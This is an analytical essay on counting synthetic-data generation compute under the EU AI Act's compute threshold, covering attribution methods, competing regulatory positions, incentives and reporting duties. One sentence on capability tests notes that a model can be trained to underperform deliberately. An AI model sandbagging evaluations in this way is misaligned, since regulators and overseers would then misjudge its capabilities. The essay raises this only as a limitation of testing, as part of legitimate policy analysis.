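Training compute is about 6 × parameters × training tokens, so every token takes roughly the same number of operations, whether or not it is synthetic. If 3 trillion of a model's 15 trillion training tokens are synthetic and the model trains on each token once, the synthetic part accounts for 20% of the training compute. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that is 1.8 × 10^24 of the total 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

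Repeated text adds to training compute on every pass. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 200 billion tokens in total, using 75 billion synthetic tokens once and 10 billion tokens of web text 12.5 times. The synthetic text was 88% of the unique tokens but accounted for only 37.5% of the training compute.

Long documents need a correction because the model compares each token with the earlier ones in the same text. In the forward pass, this adds an average of about

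2 × layers × document length × width

operations per token, where width is how many numbers represent a token within the model. A model with 80 layers and a width of 10,000 has about 100 billion parameters. The comparisons add about 3% to its compute per token for documents of 4,000 tokens, and about 100% for documents of 128,000. If a fifth of the tokens came from the long documents and the rest from the short ones, the long documents would take about a third of the compute. The correction disappears if the developer packs all the text into windows of the same length and the model compares tokens across the whole window.

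Some training stages adjust only some of the parameters. A developer may freeze the model and train small added parts, called adapters, throughout its layers. The computer still has to run the forward pass and carry the error back through the frozen layers, but it can skip computing adjustments to the frozen parameters, so training takes about 4 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6. If the developer trains only the last tenth of the layers, the computer doesn't have to carry the error back through the earlier layers, and training takes about 2.4 FLOP per parameter per token.

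If Microsoft's claim about isolating compute refers to the training run, its phi-4 model is a counterexample. Synthetic text accounted for 40% of phi-4's training run, or about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and rewritten web pages accounted for 15%, or about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. These figures exclude the synthetic part of the code data, which mixed synthetic and raw code and made up another 20% of the training tokens. They also exclude any unidentified AI-written web pages. The EU count doesn't need this split because it includes the whole training run.

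### Retraining without the data

The most direct way to measure what a dataset contributed is to train the model again without it. The answer depends on what replaces the dataset. If nothing does, the new model also trains on fewer tokens. If the developer fills the gap with web text, the comparison shows only how much better or worse the dataset is than web text. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing a whole mixture are different changes, and that an estimate for one doesn't carry over to another.

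In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed every sentence they could find with a particular grammatical pattern, retrained small models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, and tested whether the models still preferred correct sentences to incorrect ones. One pattern involved words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative ("I'm not playing anymore"). For the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, removing these sentences lowered accuracy from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

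Facts were harder to remove. The team trained another model on Wikipedia and tested it on facts whose two main terms, such as a country and its capital, appeared together in at least 10 sentences. Removing the sentences that contained both terms, and many that contained only one, lowered accuracy from 20.5% to 17.3%. Some answers improved, for example because removing "Warsaw" from the data eliminated a wrong alternative to "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic.

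Retraining takes too much compute to use routinely on large models. Removing the 3 trillion synthetic tokens from the 100-billion-parameter model's data and training again would take another 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Results also vary randomly between runs, so a careful developer would need to retrain several times.

### Why contributions don't add up

Even with unlimited retraining, a developer would not always find one correct figure for each source. Suppose it trains models without datasets A or B, with A, with B, and with both, then gives each model a maths test. The scores in this example are invented.

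| Datasets | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar collections of maths problems | 40 | 60 | 60 | 62 |
| An explanation of some notation, and problems that use it | 40 | 42 | 42 | 60 |

The two collections of problems overlap, and together they raise the score by 22 points. Removing either one from the full mixture lowers the score by 2 points, which suggests that together they contributed only 4. Adding either one to a model trained on neither raises the score by 20 points, which suggests that they contributed 40.

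The explanation and the problems depend on each other. Removing either one lowers the score by 18 points. These losses sum to 36 points, although the two datasets together added only 20.

Synthetic data normally overlaps with its source material because a rephrased web page has much the same content as the original. A developer might find that removing either the rephrased pages or the originals does little harm, even though removing both would hurt the model's performance.

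### Data Shapley

Data Shapley uses the Shapley split to divide a model's performance among its training data. The same split can also divide the compute used to generate data. For the overlapping datasets, A adds 20 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 11. B's share is also 11, and the two add up to the correct total of 22. But removing A would lower the score by only 2 points.

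An exact calculation requires a model for every possible combination of sources. Ten sources need 1,024 models, and twenty need more than a million. According to *Fast-DataShapley* (2025), the original method reduces this number by adding data in randomly sampled orders and ignoring further additions once they make little difference. It still involves training many models.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid retraining by calculating each training example's value while the model trains. At each step, they compare the direction in which the example pushes the parameters with the direction that would reduce the model's error on a chosen test text. The example gets a positive value if the two directions agree and a negative one if they conflict. They then add up its values over the whole run.

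For GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, the simpler version of this method took hardly any extra time. A more accurate version, which gives less credit to examples that resemble others in the same batch, roughly doubled the training time. About 16% of the texts in a well-known dataset had negative values. A new model trained without them reached the same test error in about 25% fewer steps.

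The method is therefore useful for cleaning data, but the values depend on when and how the model trains. When the test text was mathematical, the value of general web pages was positive in the first few steps, then turned negative, and finally settled near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that general text matters early because it teaches the basics of language.

The values also depend on the optimiser, the rule for turning errors into parameter changes. In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated values by retraining the same model on the same data with two common optimisers, and the correlation between the two sets of values was only about 0.06. They then adapted the one-run method to Adam, the kind of optimiser most developers use, with training running at about 95% of its normal speed.

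Their values matched the measured effects of single training steps almost perfectly. Predicting how a model would turn out if it had never seen the data is much harder. The largest model in their speed tests had 124 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the model in the examples here.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a finished model would change if one training example had slightly less weight. It uses the gradient, which shows how a small change to each parameter would affect the model's error on a given text:

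influence of z on q = g(q) × H⁻¹ × g(z)

Here g(z) is the gradient for the training example z, and g(q) is the gradient for a test text q. H describes how the training error curves around the model's current parameters. The formula uses the inverse of H to estimate where the parameters would settle if z had less weight.

H has an entry for every pair of parameters, so a model with 100 billion parameters has 10^22 entries. Nobody can store or invert a table that large, so researchers use approximations. Just calculating the gradients for a whole dataset takes about as much compute as training on it once. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore scored a sample of 5 million sentences. When testing facts, they added the relevant sentences to the sample.

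The researchers already knew from retraining which sentences had taught their models a pattern or a fact, so they could check whether influence functions found them. They looked at the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores for each test sentence. With the best approximation, up to 86% of these had the right grammatical pattern for phrases such as "there are few cars", but only 30% did for words such as "himself". A simple keyword search found the right pattern for "himself" every time. Many of the wrong results were still related, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself".

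For facts, at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both of the fact's main terms. Larger models don't seem to solve the problem. In earlier work that Sindlinger and colleagues cite, Ruis and colleagues tested models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

A high score also doesn't guarantee that removing a document will have much effect. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic output reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Using the scores to pick out individual tokens and suppress their effect during training worked much better. *From Reweighting to Rewriting*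 (2026) cites other studies of language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of filtering or reweighting data.

Estimating the influence of a whole dataset is harder still. The usual method adds up the scores of its examples, but *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that this overcounts near-duplicates. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction for each pair of examples. The correction brought the estimates closer to the results of retraining in six tests, but the models were small classifiers, not language models. The paper also uses the method to choose fine-tuning data for an 8-billion-parameter language model. The method beat the other selection methods on five of seven tasks, while standard influence scores did worse than choosing at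 random.

### Comparing whole mixtures

A developer who only wants to know which of several mixtures is best doesn't need a score for each document. It can train small models of various sizes on each mixture and fit a scaling law such as

loss = E + A / D^α + B / P^β

where loss is the model's prediction error, D is the number of training tokens and P the number of parameters. The other letters are constants that the developer estimates separately for each mixture. The resulting curves predict how larger models would perform.

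Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, did this for 23 datasets, training more than 2,000 models with between 100 million and 8 billion parameters. The curves often crossed, so the best dataset for a small model might not be the best for a large one. Mixtures of synthetic and web text consistently beat either kind alone, but the best proportion changed with the amount of compute.

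This makes it risky to extend the results to models near a legal threshold. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, the top of both ranges in the study, takes about 10^22 FLOP. The EU threshold for systemic-risk models is a thousand times higher.

The value of a synthetic dataset also depends on the model that trains on it. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, Qin, Dong and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model reached its best maths performance after about 1 trillion synthetic tokens, while a 3-billion-parameter model needed 4 trillion. The second trillion tokens would therefore have helped the smaller model but not the larger one.

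### Equal training compute, different abilities

Yang and colleagues provide the best controlled evidence on synthetic pre-training data. They kept the model and the number of training tokens the same and changed only the data. One model was trained on a limited set of web text repeated 20 times. Another was trained on the same text with fewer repeats, plus synthetic documents that a generator had written from it. A third had access to far more web text. The table gives the models' average accuracy on six question-answering tests.

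| Model and training tokens | Repeated web text | With synthetic text | With more web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 47.7% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| 3 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 55.4% | 56.2% | 57.1% |
| 6 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 58.3% | 59.6% | 60.6% |

Synthetic text gave 42% to 58% of the improvement that additional web text gave. The gain is more impressive because the generator was trained only on the same limited web text, with no stronger model involved.

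The comparison is equal only in training compute. In the 200-billion-token experiment, a 3-billion-parameter generator used about 4.5 × 10^20 FLOP to generate 75 billion tokens. That is an eighth of the compute for the training run, not counting the compute used to process the generator's input documents or to train the generator. The experiment doesn't show whether using that extra compute to train for longer would have helped as much, though after 20 repeats it probably wouldn't have.

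Choosing better human-written text can make a larger difference. Dwarkesh Podcast, an interview series that also publishes research, compared training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 by training small models with different combinations of them. Reaching the same score took a twelfth as much compute with the 2025 dataset as with the 2019 one. Switching from the 2019 training method to the 2025 one reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

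The team considers the gains from data and from training methods mostly independent, because adding a separate effect for each explains 88% of the variation in test scores. If they were fully independent, making both changes would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 44, but the team's combined estimate, a factor of 1.57 per year, comes to only about 15 over six years. So even the separate gains from data and training methods don't multiply to the combined estimate.

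The largest of these models used 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold. None of the tests was designed to measure the effect of synthetic data. The team expects data quality to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to also learn from poorer text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that better data may explain most of the progress usually credited to new algorithms, but its estimates are very uncertain.

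### Which figures could a legal count use?

A legal count could use the token-based share of training compute, because two people with the same training records should get almost the same figure. Correcting for long documents and frozen parameters takes only ordinary arithmetic.

Estimates of capability are useful for research and for choosing data, but unsuitable for deciding whether a model is above a legal threshold. Suppose a law counted generation compute only in proportion to how much the synthetic data improved the model. For the overlapping maths datasets, a provider could truthfully report that dataset A contributed 2, 11 or 20 points, depending on the method. It could also choose a test on which the synthetic data made little difference.

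A regulator could prescribe the test, the method and the optimiser, but it would still have to rely on approximations that researchers have only checked against retraining for small models. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence functions could lead to unfair compensation or unwarranted blame if they identify the wrong data. A provider that faced stricter duties because of such an estimate would have good grounds to challenge it.

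## Should generation compute count towards a threshold?

Developers with good records can measure generation compute, but that doesn't settle whether a law should count it. The answer now has financial consequences for providers near the EU threshold, because the EU's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The European Commission can fine a provider that breaks them up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

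Proposals for what to count can give very different totals. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples took 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A 70-billion-parameter generator used 1.68 × 10^24 FLOP to produce 12 trillion private tokens for it, and the developer kept a quarter of the tokens. Assume the developer also trained the generator for this project, using 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP on 15 trillion tokens.

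| Position | Compute added to the training run | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | None | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Erben and colleagues | None, because other models could use the same text | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| European Commission | Generation | 1.07 × 10^25 |
| Casper and colleagues | Generation, the generator's training and experiments | At least 1.70 × 10^25 |

### Counting what went into the model

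The Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data because it contributed to the model's capabilities. Counting it also makes it harder to stay below the threshold by moving work out of the training run. For example, a developer might need 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to reach a certain level of capability with ordinary data, but only 9 × 10^24 if it first uses 3 × 10^24 to generate better data. The total compute and the capability would be the same, but the second model would be below the threshold if generation didn't count.

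Casper and colleagues would count all the compute a project uses upstream of the finished model, except for openly available resources and work that only reduces risk. They argue that a narrower count understates the compute used to make the model. The Frontier Model Forum takes a much narrower approach, which would leave out discarded versions of a model.

Casper and colleagues compared their principles with the European Commission's (2025) April draft guidelines, not the final text. The draft had no exemption for public synthetic data, which they would not count because it is an open resource. The final text added this exemption, but it still excludes most experiments, which they would count.

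Under such a broad count, two companies may end up with identical models but very different totals because one found a good recipe on its first attempt and the other needed ten. A broad count is harder to evade, but it partly measures how efficiently a company does research. It would therefore suit a law aimed at the companies with the most resources better than one aimed at the most capable models.

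### Excluding data that other models could use

Erben and colleagues start from the final model's parameters. For any technique whose status is unclear, they ask two questions:

1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs that are specific to the model and depend on its current state?

Compute counts if it meets either condition. Ordinary training meets the first. The second is meant for methods in which the model's own progress shapes its training data, such as choosing new examples based on what the model currently gets wrong. If a separate generator wrote the dataset in advance, the compute it used meets neither condition, so only the compute used to train on the dataset counts.

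AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing against itself, illustrates the second question. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search program explored what might follow and chose a better one. The network then learned to suggest the better move, and the improved network played the next games. The positions were valuable because they matched the network's ability at the time, and they would have been much less useful for training a different program. Erben and colleagues would therefore count the search. It accounted for more than 99% of the compute for each move, so counting only parameter updates would have missed nearly all of the compute.

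Their other case is Tülu 405B, which AllenAI trained to prefer good answers to bad ones. The process started from a partly trained version of Tülu, called the reference model:

1. AllenAI collected prompts, and both outside models and the reference model answered them.
2. Another model graded the answers, and AllenAI paired better ones with worse ones.
3. The reference model calculated how likely it would have been to write each answer.
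4. The model in training made the same calculation, and AllenAI adjusted its parameters to make the better answers more likely relative to the reference model.

Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute for the prompts, answers, grades and pairs, since another developer could train on them. They would include the reference model's probabilities, which are useless for training any other model. Calculating them takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token and training takes 6, so with 405 billion parameters and 150 million tokens the counted compute is

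8 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^8 ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP

This is about a hundred-thousandth of the 4 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the original model.

The Tülu case also shows a problem with the test. Some of the answers came from the reference model, so they depended on the state of the model AllenAI was training. That seems to meet the second condition, but the study classes the answers as reusable and leaves them out.

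Distillation raises a similar problem. The study counts the compute a teacher model uses to provide "soft labels", the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. But if the teacher labels a fixed collection of text, the labels don't depend on the new model's state, so a developer could store them and use them to train several models.

The amounts are tiny for Tülu, but they could be large in reinforcement learning. A model may generate trillions of tokens while it learns to reason, and the developer can save the best answers to train a second model. Under this test, the compute used to generate those answers would count towards the first model's total but not the second's.

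### Does reuse mean that the compute did not contribute?

A dataset is no less useful the first time because it can be used again. A model's parameters are also reusable, and Erben and colleagues count the compute behind them. For a model made by merging several specialised versions of one base model, for example, they would count the base model's training once and add the extra training for each version. They count this compute because it directly shaped the final parameters, whereas generation compute affects them only through the text. That is a real difference, but generation compute still contributes to the final parameters indirectly.

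Opponents of counting generation compute have a better argument when they compare synthetic data with human-written data. Writing a textbook takes years of work, and a model may learn a great deal from it, but nobody adds that work to the model's compute. Nobody adds the work of carefully cleaning a dataset by hand either. If a regulator leaves out the effort behind good human data, it is odd to include the effort behind good synthetic data just because a computer did it.

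But only one of these kinds of effort is compute. The threshold is a limit on operations, and a developer can choose whether to use them for training or for generating data, but it cannot use them to get more text from human authors. The comparison therefore shows that a compute count will always miss some of what makes a model good, which is a weak reason to leave out generation compute as well.

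Erben and colleagues instead treat better data as a gain in efficiency, like a better training method, and would account for such gains when adjusting the threshold. They recommend reviewing it twice a year. This would avoid tracing each dataset, but it depends on regular updates, and the EU threshold has stayed at 10^25 since the Act became law. Lowering the threshold to account for better data would also affect developers who use no synthetic text.

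They acknowledge, however, that Recital 111 means generation compute should count under the Act.

### Does adding it improve the total?

Counting generation compute could make total compute a worse predictor of capability, even if generation compute contributes to capability. REWIRE, for example, took far more compute to generate than FinePhrase but produced weaker models. If two developers trained otherwise identical models on these datasets, the one with the weaker model would report more compute.

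Training compute has the same defect, since developers can also waste it on poor data or a badly chosen model size. Regulators use it anyway because it varies by several orders of magnitude between models, and across that range more compute usually means a more capable model. It is a poor guide for comparing two models of similar size.

On that scale, counting generation compute changes the status of few models. If generation compute is a fraction r of training compute, only models with training compute between 10^25 / (1 + r) and 10^25 FLOP move above the threshold. If models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, with as many between 1 and 2 × 10^24 as between 2 and 4 × 10^24, the share of these models that moves is log10(1 + r).

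| Generation compute as a share of training compute | Share of models between 10^24 and 10^25 that move above the threshold |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2% |
| 19%, as in the example above | 7% |
| 25%, the estimate for phi-4 | 10% |
| 100% | 30% |

Leaving out generation compute would do little harm while it stays below about a tenth of training compute. If developers begin to use as much compute for generation as for training, the total will leave out half of the compute they use.

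### Ignoring small amounts

Erben and colleagues propose letting a provider leave out techniques that together use less than 20% of total training compute, unless the regulator asks for them because of a particular risk. This would avoid most of the work of tracking small amounts of compute.

The 20% comes from measurement error, since hardware and parameter estimates differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The study recommends taking their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. This differs from each estimate by a factor of √1.4, or about 1.18, which the study rounds up to 20%. It also notes that compute thresholds are typically a factor of ten apart, so mistaking a total of 2 × 10^25 for 4 × 10^25 would be a fairly small error.

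This reasoning works only for models far from the threshold. In the example above, generation accounts for 16% of the combined total, so under the 20% rule the developer could leave it out and report 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. More generally, a model with a true total of just under 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP could stay below the threshold.

Measurement errors can also raise or lower the total, whereas an exclusion always lowers it. A provider that has already left out 19% could still underestimate the rest. The rule would work better if it applied only to models whose total would stay below the threshold with the small items included. A provider could show this with a rough upper estimate.

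### Industry's alternative

Microsoft's three claims in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* are mostly about whether anyone can measure generation compute and connect it to the final data. Its preference for capability tests is a more general reason to leave this compute out, because regulators who could measure capability directly would not need to work out how much compute went into a model's data. Microsoft adds that a compute threshold can include too many models while missing large improvements that took little compute.

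But such tests can only be run once the model exists. Erben and colleagues add that scores depend on how the tester words the questions, and that a developer can train a model to do badly on purpose. Microsoft acknowledges that benchmarks do not yet provide enough legal certainty on their own, because models soon reach the top scores and no standard approach exists.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, its other request, would reduce the number of models affected but would not resolve what to count. A model trained with 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP would still exceed the higher threshold if its developer used another 19% of that amount for generation and that compute counted.

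### Can any single total track capability?

Every total in the first table gives each operation the same weight. But Epoch AI argues, in an article with writers from Google DeepMind, that an operation can produce a much larger gain at one stage of training than at another.

Its main example compares two older OpenAI models. GPT-4o scored 48% on a test of graduate-level science questions, and o1, which had extra training in reasoning, scored 77%. On a set of difficult maths problems, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training used less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and that using the same compute to pre-train GPT-4o further would have made almost no difference.

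The example is imperfect because OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o. The version of o1 in the comparison also used more compute to answer each question, so some of the gain came from that extra compute rather than from training.

Even so, a model can easily make a gain of this kind without its total compute crossing a threshold. If a model's pre-training took 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, adding 10% for reasoning would bring the total to 9.9 × 10^24. The model would be far better at maths and science and still fall below the EU threshold.

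Small amounts of synthetic data can have a similar effect. Erben and colleagues describe a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a school maths test rose from 45% to 68% after further training on synthetic problems. The extra training took about 2% as much compute as the original training.

A regulator could give some kinds of compute more weight than others, for instance by multiplying the operations for reasoning training by ten. But the weights would be hard to choose because, as Epoch AI notes, researchers poorly understand how each training stage contributes and how the stages interact. Reasoning training works well only if the original model is already strong, so its value per operation varies. Synthetic data would be even harder to weight, because its value depends on the generator, the prompt, the source text and what else the model trains on.

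It is also becoming less clear what counts as synthetic data. For Kimi K2, Moonshot used models to create whole practice environments, including tasks, tools and the criteria for grading the results. Models can also break a maths solution into steps or decide which human-written pages to keep. Epoch AI doubts that current rules for counting operations fully capture such work. Its own estimates of training compute add pre-training and post-training together, weighting them equally, and leave out synthetic data generation.

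The article still supports using compute to choose which models to examine more closely. *Beyond Training* (2026) similarly describes compute thresholds as a useful preliminary screen that cannot govern what happens after training. It finds that none of the existing threshold regimes it reviews imposes duties based on the compute used to run a finished model.

The threshold is a screening tool, and wrongly including a model is easier to correct than wrongly leaving one out. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class, and the provider already knows how it made its data and how well the model performs. The European Commission can then accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in that class, but it first has to find out that the model might be dangerous. This favours a somewhat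 broad count, as long as the Commission deals with objections quickly.

### Why not count the generator's training?

If compute counts because it contributes to capability, the compute used to train the generator seems to count too, since an untrained generator would write useless text. The Commission excludes this compute without giving a reason.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, treat distillation and other kinds of model reuse as loopholes. According to Epoch AI, the early distilled model DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, though training it took only 3% as much compute as training the teacher. DistilBERT learned from the teacher's probabilities, not from text the teacher had written, so the result may not apply fully to synthetic datasets. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports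 that the EU, the US and the UK have no independent technical means of checking whether a developer has used distillation to get around a threshold.

Counting all of the generator's training compute would have absurd results, however. A student could train a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens with about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. If Llama 3.1 405B had generated just a million of those tokens, the total would include the 4 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Llama, and the student's model would be presumed to pose systemic risk.

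A regulator could instead assign each dataset a share of the generator's training compute in proportion to the number of tokens generated for it. If the generator in the example produces 120 trillion tokens in its lifetime, this dataset's 12 trillion tokens would be assigned 10% of the training compute, or 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP. But the provider would have to predict the generator's lifetime output, and it might not know the training compute of another company's model.

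Leaving out the compute used to train the generator is reasonable when the generator rephrases web pages, because most of the information comes from the pages and a larger generator adds little. It leaves a large gap in the count when the generator writes solutions to hard problems from what it learned in training, because the new model may gain abilities that took the generator's developer an enormous amount of compute to produce.

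A separate rule, like the one on distillation in New York's RAISE Act text of June 2025, could cover that gap without changing the total. In the EU, the Commission could use its power to designate models that fall below the threshold. Either approach would let a regulator act on a strong generator's influence without treating a small model as if it had used 10^25 operations.

### Is the exemption for public data principled?

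The Commission exempts public synthetic data because it may be hard to tell apart from other public data. That reason makes sense for scraped web pages but is much weaker for FinePhrase or Nemotron-CC, whose makers have labelled the synthetic text and described the generators.

A more principled argument is that public data is available to everyone. If every developer can use a dataset, using it is weak evidence that a model is among the most advanced. It also makes sense to count only the compute a project itself uses, as Casper and colleagues propose when they exempt open resources. On this view, a free dataset is part of every developer's starting point, like published research.

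The European Commission guidelines exempt public text, but they count the compute behind reused parameters even if anyone can download them. This difference may be justified because parameters carry over far more of a model's abilities than text does, but then the test is how much the reused material contributes, not whether it is public.

The exemption also conflicts with the general rule on contribution, because the new model learns the same things from a dataset whether or not its owner has published it. On a literal reading, publishing the synthetic text in the example above would lower the total from 1.07 × 10^25 to 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission could prevent this by limiting the exemption to data that the provider neither generated nor paid someone to generate. Web pages would stay exempt, and a small company could still use a published dataset without having to investigate its origin.

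### How the rules change incentives

Incentives matter mainly for developers near the threshold. Suppose the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model has used 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and wants to train on more text without passing 10^25. The table shows how many more tokens the developer could use under the Commission's rules, ignoring prompts and hidden reasoning.

| Source of the extra text | FLOP counted per training token | Extra tokens before reaching 10^25 |
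|---|---|---|
| Human-written or public synthetic text | 6.0 × 10^11 | 1.7 trillion |
| Private text, 7-billion-parameter generator, 25% kept | 6.6 × 10^11 | 1.5 trillion |
| Private text, 70-billion-parameter generator, all kept | 7.4 × 10^11 | 1.4 trillion |
| Private text, 70-billion-parameter generator, 25% kept | 1.2 × 10^12 | 0.9 trillion |
| Private text, 400-billion-parameter generator, 25% kept | 3.8 × 10^12 | 0.3 trillion |

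Counting generation therefore favours human-written text, although a developer may have little good human-written text left and may need to pay for a licence. Leaving generation out favours synthetic text, because the developer could generate and reject as much as it liked without adding to its counted compute. Using more compute to improve the data would then always look better than using it to train for longer.

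The rules also encourage developers to use small generators. This does little harm for rephrasing, where small models often work well and use less energy. For hard problems, though, a developer might choose a weaker generator just to keep its total compute down. Erben and colleagues warn that thresholds in general push developers towards methods that use less compute, and may discourage research into methods that need a lot of compute now but are promising in the long run.

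Because the generator's training doesn't count, a developer can also move compute into that training. Training a 7-billion-parameter generator on 150 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as training a 70-billion-parameter one on 15 trillion. But the smaller generator uses a tenth as much compute for each token it writes, and only this generation compute counts. If the two write equally useful text, the developer can lower its counted total by using the smaller one.

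If a rule counted only the compute for text a developer generated itself, the developer would have a reason to buy the same text from a supplier instead. Erben and colleagues therefore want generated and bought text treated alike, and would count neither. The Commission counts both, which also removes the advantage of buying, as long as suppliers disclose their compute.

The exemption for public data gives developers a reason to publish their datasets. Other developers and researchers would benefit, since they could study the text or train on it without generating it again. But publishing would also give competitors something valuable, so a company would probably do it only if staying below the threshold was worth more. The company might also release text it should have kept private, such as detailed answers to dangerous biology questions.

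Counting generation compute could also discourage safety work, such as generating synthetic examples that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. In *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, Microsoft similarly warns that companies could avoid small safety changes to stay below the threshold if the compute for modifications is added to the original model's total. Casper and colleagues would avoid this by exempting work that only reduces risk. Erben and colleagues oppose such exemptions because safety training can also make a model more capable, and developers often cannot separate the two effects.

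The compute involved is probably too small for an exemption to matter much. Erben and colleagues estimate that one whole stage of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of its pre-training compute. Safety examples would usually make up only part of such a stage. An exemption would help a few developers within about 1% of the threshold and give many others a reason to describe ordinary training data as safety data.

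## How can providers report it, and can regulators check?

Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 FLOP or of learning that it will. A provider can learn this before training begins, so one near the threshold needs a figure for generation compute early, and records to support it.

### When to notify

The European Commission expects providers to estimate cumulative compute before they start the large pre-training run. Developers plan such a run and reserve chips for it well in advance, so they can usually tell by then whether the model will pass the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider notifies the Commission. Otherwise, the provider has to keep monitoring its actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's lifecycle.

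In the notification, the provider gives the total to two significant figures and describes how it made the estimate, including any approximations. It doesn't have to give a separate figure for synthetic data, and rounding can hide the amount completely. If training takes 1.20 × 10^25 FLOP and generating the synthetic data takes 4.2 × 10^23, the total is 1.24 × 10^25. The provider would report 1.2 × 10^25, the same as for training alone.

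The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run, but the cumulative count also includes compute the provider used before then to generate private data, perhaps for another model. That amount is already fixed, so the provider only needs to find the records.

Data the provider hasn't generated yet is harder to include because the keep rate may change. Suppose the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model expects to keep half of what its 70-billion-parameter generator writes. It forecasts a total of 9.84 × 10^24 FLOP, so it doesn't notify. Partway through generation, it finds that its filter keeps only a quarter of the text, which raises the forecast to 1.07 × 10^25. The two-week notification period starts when the developer learns this, even if the training run hasn't begun.

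If the supplier of a bought dataset discloses a high rejection rate only after training has started, the two weeks would presumably start then.

It is less clear how to treat data generated for an update to a model that is already on the market. Recital 111 covers work done before deployment, but the Commission wants providers to monitor compute throughout the model's lifecycle, which continues after release. The Commission also regards further development by the same provider as part of the same model. A cautious provider would add the compute used to generate the new data to the model's total before releasing the update.

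If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can itself place the model in the systemic-risk class and fine the provider. The stricter duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition, not from the Commission's decision. They also apply while the Commission considers a provider's argument that its model doesn't belong in the class.

### What the existing forms cover

Providers that follow the EU's Code of Practice also document each model in a standard form. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) presents the form as an easy way to compile the information that the Act requires. Under the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, providers share some items proactively with companies that build on the model. They give the AI Office its items only on request, and the AI Office has to state the legal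 basis and purpose of the request.

According to *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm AKD, the form has one heading for the data used for training, testing and validation and another for computational resources during training. Annex XI of the Act, which sets out the required documentation, has the same division. A provider can therefore describe a synthetic dataset in one place and report total compute in another without connecting the two.

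All providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, must also publish a summary of their training data. The summary is mainly for people with a legitimate interest in the data, such as copyright holders, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content*. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists synthetic data as one of the source types in the summary. Providers must disclose whether they used synthetic data from other AI models, identify those models and describe their training origins, according to Mondaq's *European Commission releases mandatory template for public disclosure of AI training data*.

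Knowing a generator's name is useful, but the summary doesn't give enough information to calculate generation compute. In the template's general section, the European Commission (2025) asks about the training data after pre-processing, so the reported size leaves out text that filters have removed. The sizes are also very rough, with one option for text running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold range.

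The summary and the compute count may also cover different synthetic data. According to *What is the Content Training Summary Template?*, a guide by the software vendor ISMS.online, the summary's synthetic data category excludes the use of AI models to clean or enrich data. NVIDIA's use of Phi-4 to clean web pages containing code would then probably fall outside the category. The compute for this cleaning still seems to belong in the cumulative total if the cleaned data is private, because the cleaning helped make the model more capable.

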